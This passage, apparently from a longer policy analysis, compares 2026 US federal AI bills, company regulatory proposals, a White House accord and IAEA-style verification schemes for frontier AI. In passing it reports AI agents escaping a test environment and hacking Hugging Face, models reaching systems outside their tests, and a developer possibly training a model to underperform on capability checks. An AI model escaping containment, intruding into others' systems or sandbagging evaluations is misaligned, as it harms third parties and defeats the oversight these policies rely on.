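In October Sacks made a more specific complaint about what he called an "Anthropic-written" bill circulating in Congress, arguing that its threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. Cheaper chips will bring more companies above the threshold, but Anthropic's published framework would still exempt a start-up that met neither of its financial tests. Sacks's criticism would be justified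 for a bill that had the compute threshold but not the financial tests. Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies, according to an essay in Lawfare.

Cohere, a smaller developer that had earlier criticised compute thresholds, asked in the title of a blog post who gets to define the rules for AI. According to Khan's analysis of OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would write the methods for measuring recursive self-improvement, but it would work with the leading developers and use their measurements. This matters because whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, and Khan thinks this influence would last longer than any influence over the statute. The same problem is more open in Google's plan, which would put industry representatives on the board of the body that sets the standards.

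Excluding the companies would not solve this, since they employ many of the people who understand the models. Khan suggests publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and leaving the final decision to the public body. Because there are only about five frontier developers, Khan also thinks government staff could do the assessments themselves, without a new industry of private assessors. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommended accepting an offer that AI executives made to world leaders in June, if governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable.

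Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection is strongest against the September plan's second step, in which companies would help set limits on their own progress. It is weaker against the November plan, which would bind Anthropic by law and let the government or licensed testers stop its training runs. OpenAI had also said in June that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI.

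Amodei's critics disagree about the remedy. Karpf wanted outsiders to restrain the companies, while Sacks opposed an approval regime. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

### Harms outside the frontier plans

After comparing the companies' proposals, Pielemeier and colleagues called for rules that are grounded in human rights and clearly assign responsibility and liability. Such rules would require a wider view of harm than the frontier plans take. Khan notes that OpenAI's definition of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses, which most AI regulation addresses and which impose continuing costs on companies that sell AI products. Khan considers the narrow definition defensible, because catastrophes belong in a frontier law, but also convenient for the companies.

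Tech Policy Press published a similar criticism of Google's plan. The critic argued that Google's proposal to give frontier AI a special regulator and leave most other AI to existing law was helping to define which harms count as AI problems. Google does devote much of its paper to children, jobs, privacy and copyright, but it did not propose a regulator for any of them, and on privacy it asks mainly for technical standards and incentives.

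Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, trace the problem to older technology markets that the United States never properly regulated. Developers train models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, using cloud infrastructure, and people reach AI through search engines and app stores. Ramzanali and Lenhart compare new frontier rules to software built on bad code, where each addition is harder to make than the last. They want Congress to fix the regulation of these older markets and create a new expert agency. This would affect Google much more than Anthropic, because Google also owns a search engine, an app store and a cloud business.

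A woman whom biased hiring software scores too low would gain little from any of these plans, because none of the three companies proposed requiring anyone to test the software for bias before an employer uses it. The human oversight in Google's plan might help her if the reviewer noticed the bias. Anthropic's plan would let her state require more, and OpenAI's proposed preemption would probably not block a state hiring law either.

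## Washington in 2026: federal bills, preemption and a voluntary accord

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have covered state laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. That would have suspended Colorado's law on hiring along with any state law on frontier models, and Congress offered no federal rules in exchange. Supporters later shortened the moratorium to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

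Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had urged the Senate to pass the moratorium, the Financial Times reported that June. OpenAI had made a similar proposal in March, asking the White House for relief from state AI bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the moratorium in the New York Times as too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. A company trying to deflect regulation would most want preemption with no federal rule, so the lobbying is fairly strong evidence that the companies behind it were trying to do that, particularly Microsoft, which had endorsed federal licensing in 2023.

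Republican lawmakers tried again in November 2025 to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If EPIC is right, opponents of state AI laws need Congress to override them. In 2026, two members of Congress offered these opponents a trade.

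### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had wanted more oversight of AI, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft combined federal duties for frontier developers with three years of preemption. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and that Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

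The 269-page draft also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its frontier rules closely followed California's SB 53. They would apply to developers with a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $50 million, with heavier duties above $500 million. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and model reports, and report the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt.

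#### Licensed private verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) goes beyond state law mainly by adding independent verification organizations, private bodies that CAISI would license to examine large developers. In Illinois, an auditor will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, while a federal verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the verifier a lot of room for judgment.

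Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who helped develop the idea, defended it in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She would not simply pay CAISI to run the tests, because she says adequate tests do not exist yet. The best independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and she thinks a compulsory market would draw money and talent into the science of measuring AI.

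Developers would pay their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. Bullock expects this to ruin the Illinois audits eventually, because companies will prefer the auditors who cause them the least trouble. He thinks the federal system could do better because CAISI could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licences. But the draft also protected verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed willful misconduct, so a careless verifier could lose its licence but would not owe damages.

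Developers could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. A large developer that refused for 30 days to hire a verifier could owe $30 million. This looks much heavier than California's maximum of $1 million per violation, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws set no clear daily limit, so a state might be able to penalize several violations on one day.

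The consequences for a company that hired a verifier and ignored its advice are less clear. Hadfield wrote that a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous. Bullock doubted that the draft required a developer to do anything meaningful about a verifier's recommendations. The penalty clause supports his doubts because it covers breaches of listed duties and false statements but does not mention unsafe models.

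#### Preemption of rules on development

In return, states could no longer enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development as nearly everything a developer does before release, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough. States could still regulate what happens at or after release and enforce laws that apply to everyone.

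This clause was not limited to frontier models or catastrophic risk. Bullock thinks a court would consider a state law's practical effect as well as its stated subject. He cites a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling meat from pigs treated inhumanely. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect did this. In the same way, a state could not escape preemption by rewriting a rule on training models as a rule on selling them.

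On that reading, the draft would also displace part of a Texas law against developing AI that produces child sexual abuse material. It might also displace child safety rules for chatbots, if a company could comply with them only by changing how it trains its model. None of the draft's frontier duties would replace these protections.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the draft, argued that fifty different state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China while doing little for consumers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

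Bullock thought the draft's frontier rules were the best anyone had proposed at the federal level, but that its preemption would make it harmful overall. He would have accepted a narrower trade in which federal rules on catastrophic risk replaced state rules on the same subject. He also worried that the draft would block stronger rules that states might want in 2027 or 2028, as the risks became harder to deny.

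### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It had six sponsors, three from each party. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Houchin cited the escape as the kind of incident that should not be kept secret.

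The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
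| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The small firm in the earlier example trained one model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $40 million a year and spends $300 million a year on research. It had no frontier duties under the June draft because its revenue was below $50 million. Over three years at the same rate, it would earn $120 million and spend $900 million. The FRONTIER Act would therefore require it to report on its models and disclose incidents, but its spending would be $100 million short of the level that requires a safety framework.

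The bill would send incident reports to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would also license the verifiers. The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less than 10^26 FLOP, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models, much as California's legislature would under SB 53.

#### The emergency power

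The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power covers training and internal use as well as release. It works in steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
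2. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order on the basis of a written finding. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding.

A developer that disobeys could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who willfully disobeys could go to prison for up to ten years.

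Suppose tests shortly before launch show that a very large developer's new model substantially helps users make a biological weapon. If the verifier thinks the risk is imminent, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could stop the launch. This is stronger than OpenAI's June plan, which would leave the decision with the company. But the secretary does not have to act, and smaller developers have no verifier to report the risk.

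Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the developer would still make the first decision about whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it. ARI also criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee could report to the government through the bill's incident system, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for doing so. The June draft had protected people who reported violations of federal law.

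#### Preemption of three functions

The bill limits preemption to three functions that the federal government would take over: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how companies manage those risks, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office identifies the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the ones targeted for preemption. The bill expressly leaves states free to protect minors and to regulate businesses that use AI.

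This is close to the trade Bullock had said he would accept. Representative Scott Peters credited the improvement to advice from researchers, experts and civil society groups.

The drafting is still loose in places. The clause on incident reporting covers safety incidents involving any AI model, not only frontier models or catastrophes. A court might therefore stop a state from requiring the developer of a small medical model to report errors that injure patients. ARI warned that courts might apply the clause to laws that protect patients and consumers.

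### A training-data rule and a hiring rule under both bills

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, which artists and writers might use to find out whether a company trained on their work. Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly preempt the law. California could reply that the duty to publish arises only at release, and that the draft left release to the states, but the information concerns training and the duty falls on the developer.

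The FRONTIER Act displaces a rule on training disclosures only if those disclosures relate to catastrophic risk. AB 2013 is mostly useful for issues like copyright and privacy, so it should survive. A developer might argue that a summary listing data on dangerous viruses relates to catastrophic risk, but that would be a weak reason to strike down the whole law.

Colorado's new law on automated decisions is harder to classify because it puts duties on both the employer and the developer. Bullock lists it among the laws the June draft would almost certainly displace. The Future of Privacy Forum is more cautious, saying that laws covering both developers and users would create uncertainty. An applicant rejected by biased hiring software would probably keep the right to an explanation from the employer, because that rule concerns use. The developer's duties would be at greater risk if they required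 work before release.

Both parts of the Colorado law should survive under the FRONTIER Act. The bill expressly protects the rules on employers. It does not expressly protect the developer's duties in the same way, but those duties fall outside the preempted functions because unfair ranking of job applicants is not a catastrophic risk.

The table also includes a stronger rule that a state might later pass, which would require a developer to test hiring software for bias before selling it.

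| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of training data | Probably displaced | Probably survives |
| Tell applicants about hiring software and explain its role | Probably survives | Survives |
| Test hiring software for bias before sale | Probably displaced | Probably survives |
| Publish a framework for catastrophic risk | Displaced | Displaced |

The June draft would therefore have put frontier duties on a few companies while freeing developers of all kinds from state rules on other harms, which is what critics of frontier-only regulation fear. The FRONTIER Act shows that Congress can write frontier rules without exempting developers from those state rules.

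### When state duties would end and federal duties begin

ARI's other main complaint is about timing. Preemption would begin as soon as the FRONTIER Act became law and would never expire, whereas in the June draft it lapsed after three years. The federal duties would start later. The government would have 180 days to set up the incident reporting system, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and be audited. Verification would take longer still, because the government would first have to write the licensing rules, and a developer could then wait up to a year after the first verifier was licensed.

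For up to a year, California could no longer make companies follow their published frameworks, and the federal government could not yet do so. The loss would be smaller for audits, because Illinois's do not start until January 2028, which is about when federal audits would begin if Congress passed the bill in early 2027. Congress could close the gap by delaying preemption until the matching federal duty took effect. This would add little burden for a sincere company, since it already has to comply with the state laws.

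### How the bill compares with the companies' plans

No plan that a developer published in 2026 fully matches the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's comes closest on state law, since it would also replace state frontier laws with a national framework, but it includes no power to block a release.

The bill meets Anthropic's June condition that preemption cover only specific functions. It is weaker than Anthropic's plan in some respects, with a compute threshold ten times as high, but its emergency power covers training and internal use. By November, Amodei wanted states to be able to go further on frontier safety, which the bill would not allow. It is evidently not the "Anthropic-written" bill that David Sacks attacked in October, which had a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

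Google also proposed starting at 10^26 FLOP, but it wanted industry representatives on the standards body's board, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to show they are independent of the AI industry. Meta rejects review before release. The bill would not make the company wait for approval, but a verifier would examine its safeguards throughout the year.

Supporters have had trouble moving the bill forward. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, hoped for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill that month as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the larger June draft had become law by early December 2026.

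### A voluntary order and a compulsory withdrawal

On 2 June, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine new models up to 30 days before release, mainly for hacking ability. The order expressly imposed no licensing requirement.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. The government cited national security. According to Hadfield, Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same thing and that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence. The government let the model return on 1 July.

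Bullock called the action a de facto licensing regime. He objected that officials had improvised with powers not designed for AI and had given the company no due process, but he did not say whether Fable 5 was too dangerous to sell. After the action, showing officials a new model was still voluntary for other developers, but they knew that the government could take the model off the market.

The FRONTIER Act would restrict such improvisation by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Under that procedure, a company would get a hearing and a written reason it could challenge. A developer could sue if officials used another route, though the government might still use export controls by citing a lesser danger.

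The administration kept the details of its voluntary framework secret. In September ARI (2026) and more than two dozen other groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish it. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and entrench the leading companies' models. The concern is reasonable, since a start-up cannot prepare for a review whose standards it has never seen, but it does not show that the large companies wanted the secrecy. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

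### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name he now prefers for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

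The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls would monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team would check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
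3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. This repeats the industry's offer to write the standards itself, which Yew and Judge had identified as a way of steering regulators.

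Some of these promises are useful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their tests. Executives would also find it harder to mislead a board that hears directly from an outside auditor. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organizations' systems. The fourth layer might have brought those warnings to the board.

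But the accord creates no legal duty or penalty, and nobody outside the companies is responsible for enforcing it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. If a company wanted to release a model that helps users make biological weapons, its auditor could warn the board, but the accord would give neither the auditor nor the government the power to stop the release.

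Meta's signature is good evidence that the accord demands little, because Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice and its chief executive had rejected review before release weeks earlier. Amodei also signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

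On the same day, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made government review of frontier models mandatory. The timing fits Maxwell and colleagues' account of voluntary restraint that heads off stricter law, but it does not show that the accord defeated the bill, since Trump had already resisted calls for new safety rules. The accord also says that laws may eventually make sense. Two months after Anthropic signed, Amodei asked Congress for compulsory testing and a power to block models, which counts against the view that Anthropic signed to head off stricter law. That motive is more plausible for a company that signs the accord and then opposes any law that would enforce the same four layers.

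### Compliance with the 2023 commitments

The White House had obtained similar promises in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The commitments included testing models inside and outside the company before release, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, marking AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what models could and could not do. Nine more companies, including Nvidia and Apple, joined over the following year.

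Where the commitments concerned particular models, they applied only to those more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model then on the market. The companies were again accepting rules for their next products but not for the ones they were already selling, as Altman had proposed to the Senate two months earlier. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, and they did not keep the government from acting. President Biden's executive order added some binding reporting duties that October.

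*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on evidence the companies had made public. OpenAI did best, with 83%, but the average was slightly above half. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

The researchers could count only what companies disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defenses in detail, so a zero does not prove that a company's security was poor. But the public could not tell whether a company with a zero had kept one of the most important promises.

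An outside auditor could solve this problem by inspecting the defenses without publishing them, so the 2026 accord improves on the 2023 commitments in this respect. But the auditor's report goes to the company's own board. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to publish a redacted copy of its audit and send one to the government, so outsiders would at least learn whether the auditor had found a serious failure.

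## An IAEA for AI: how such an agency would work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons, but it has little power to forbid nuclear activities. OpenAI's founders proposed a similar agency for superintelligence in May 2023, and AI executives have often made the comparison since. Such an agency could go well beyond the White House accord of September 2026, but how far would depend on whether it could inspect developers and whether it could forbid them to train or release a model.

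### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology while keeping it out of weapons. Most of its inspections rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to be checked. The checks work roughly as follows:

1. A state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves each site.
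2. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count and weigh items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind.
3. If the accounts don't add up and the state cannot explain why, the matter goes to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can find the state in breach and tell it to put things right.
4. The Board reports the breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

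The accounting in the second step is subtraction:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 101 kg, 9 kg is missing, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb.

This method works only for material a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while accepting regular inspections. The agency responded with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places, but only in states that sign it.

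The IAEA also cannot compel a state to do anything. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency's Board had reported it to the Security Council, which was the most the agency could do.

The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, do not have to accept these checks and have volunteered only some civilian sites. An agency for AI would have to make checks compulsory for the United States and China, because they have the most advanced AI.

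### Chips and data centres in place of uranium

AI chips are the closest equivalent of uranium. A frontier training run needs many thousands of these expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. A data centre with 100,000 of them draws well over 100 megawatts, so it is hard to hide from anyone who watches the electricity grid. Governments could declare their chips and data centres, and inspectors could count them.

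The harder problem is finding out what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Suppose the site has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which manages about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in training. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days with every chip at work. The owner would find it hard to pass that off as ordinary business. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about seven hours, or 1% of the site's work in a month, so inspectors would have to account for nearly everything the site did to be sure that no such run had taken place. A limit that applies only to the very largest runs is therefore much easier to check than a strict one.

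*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check how chips have been used. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a log of the data and settings used. Inspectors could then rerun short stretches of the training to see whether the log reproduced the snapshots. A snapshot that no declared run explained would be a warning sign, as missing plutonium is for nuclear inspectors. Inspectors would need access to code and data that companies guard closely. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces huge amounts of text as part of its training.

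The comparison with nuclear material fails more seriously once a model exists. An inventory would show that 8 kg of stolen plutonium was missing, but it would not show that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original would still be there and the number of chips would not have changed. The copy also runs on far fewer chips than were needed to train the model.

Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did when the treaty was signed. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its equivalent of the 8 kg threshold and finding smaller groups of chips.

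The IAEA deals with governments, which license nuclear plants and can order an operator to let inspectors in. The leading AI models belong to private companies, and no US law gives officials, let alone foreign inspectors, a general right to inspect their data centres. Congress would have to create that right before the United States could offer it to a world agency. If the United States or China broke the rules, the case would go to the UN Security Council, where both have a veto.

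### What industry leaders have asked for

OpenAI's 2023 essay proposed an agency that could both inspect and forbid. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted to build such an agency in stages. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that the world could start with a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, add an international safety research laboratory like CERN, the physics laboratory, and perhaps one day create an IAEA equivalent to audit models. His July 2026 plan for a US-led body was also gradual.

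Altman kept returning to the idea in 2026, but proposed fewer powers for the agency. In June, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organization should make it possible for the world to slow frontier development when necessary. They did not say it should have the power to inspect anyone or order a slowdown. They also wrote that OpenAI hoped to have AI doing a significant part of its research by March 2028, so the organization would have to exist fairly soon to be of use.

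On 1 July Altman proposed in the Financial Times that the US lead an international forum on AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules. He named the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models. The offer of access resembles the nuclear bargain, in which states that give up weapons get help with civilian technology. It would also give the forum some leverage, because a country that broke the rules could lose access to the best models. But the leverage would work on countries that buy AI rather than those that build it, and SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question.

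#### The September standards and the Security Council

OpenAI published its most detailed international plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September 2026. The company wanted the United States to lead an effort to write technical standards through CAISI and the AI safety institutes of other countries, such as Japan, Kenya and the UK. The standards would cover how to measure AI's part in building its successors, when automated research should trigger an immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents.

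OpenAI's plan would not create an inspectorate or an authority that could restrict deployment. According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to adopt them. Common definitions would still be useful, because two countries cannot agree on a limit until they measure the same thing. A shared scale of severity would also help a government decide when to warn another.

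Altman went slightly further when he addressed the UN Security Council two days later. He wanted standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). He also said companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control, but he did not say who would judge that case. Amodei spoke at the same meeting and called the problem bigger than any one company. Both companies had released new models within the previous week (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

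At the same time, OpenAI was working on a private alternative. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on 15 September that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, as Google's FARO is. By October they disagreed about whether the body should test models itself or leave testing to others, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026).

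#### What Altman told his staff

At a staff meeting in October, Altman described three possible ways to develop AI safely, according to Huxiu's account of The Information's report *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Governments could create a body like the IAEA, the leading laboratories could merge, or one company could get so far ahead that it could stop the others. Altman preferred the first and firmly opposed the last. He hoped to settle on a direction within a year, but told staff that OpenAI could not risk giving up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to agree.

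This is better evidence of his views than a speech to legislators would be, because he was talking to employees. It suggests that he does want an international agency, but that OpenAI would keep racing until one existed. A sincere company in a race might do that, but so would a company with no intention of slowing down.

#### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that commercial and national competition had benefits but humanity had to keep control of its future. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

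They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score. Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms. An inspector could measure it directly, given access to the model and some text it had never seen. But a developer could train a model to do slightly worse on such tests, and predicting text well is only loosely related to skill at hacking or biology.

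Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the proposal did not include a first limit, a body to check it or a penalty for exceeding it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair to the current proposal, although OpenAI did suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, contrasted OpenAI's post with Anthropic's announcement, a few hours earlier, that it was delaying its next model. OpenAI could answer that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, which it says did real harm to its competitive position.

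#### Amodei and China

Amodei has asked for an agreement between governments rather than an agency. In November he described the third step of his September plan as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. He did not outline what the limits would be.

Amodei paid more attention to verification than Altman did. He called the outside evaluators in his plan the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. Evaluators inside a company could see what its chips were doing, which counting the chips cannot show. But it is hard to imagine the United States letting Chinese evaluators work inside Anthropic, or China letting American ones work inside its developers.

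China would also have reason to suspect the terms. Amodei wrote that pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". By accepting a limit on the rate of progress combined with chip controls, China would be agreeing to stay behind. That resembles entrenchment between countries, whatever Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down. He is open about wanting to preserve the US lead, but this aim makes an agreement harder to reach.

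The table compares the powers in these proposals.

| Proposal | Power to inspect | Power to forbid |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, May 2023 | Yes, above a threshold | Yes, it could restrict deployment |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | None stated | None stated, though slowing development is a goal |
| Altman's forum, July 2026 | None stated | Could withhold AI from those who break the rules |
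| Hassabis's US-led body, July 2026 | Tests of models shared voluntarily at first | Could coordinate a slowdown |
| OpenAI's standards, September 2026 | No | No; each government decides what to adopt |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | No body named | Limits in principle, with nobody to enforce them |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Evaluators inside companies; nothing specific for China | Governments would have to agree on any limits |

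The companies made their strongest proposal for a world agency in 2023, before the models it would have covered existed. By late 2026 OpenAI had such models, or was close to having them, and it formally proposed standards that a country could ignore. This pattern fits deflection, but OpenAI may also have concluded that governments would never accept the 2023 version.

### The draft treaty of November 2025

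*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty drafted outside the technology industry, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition and govern it through an executive council, which could admit other powers later.

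The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's upper threshold and a hundredth of California's. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would prohibit training another model like it from scratch. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would have needed approval.

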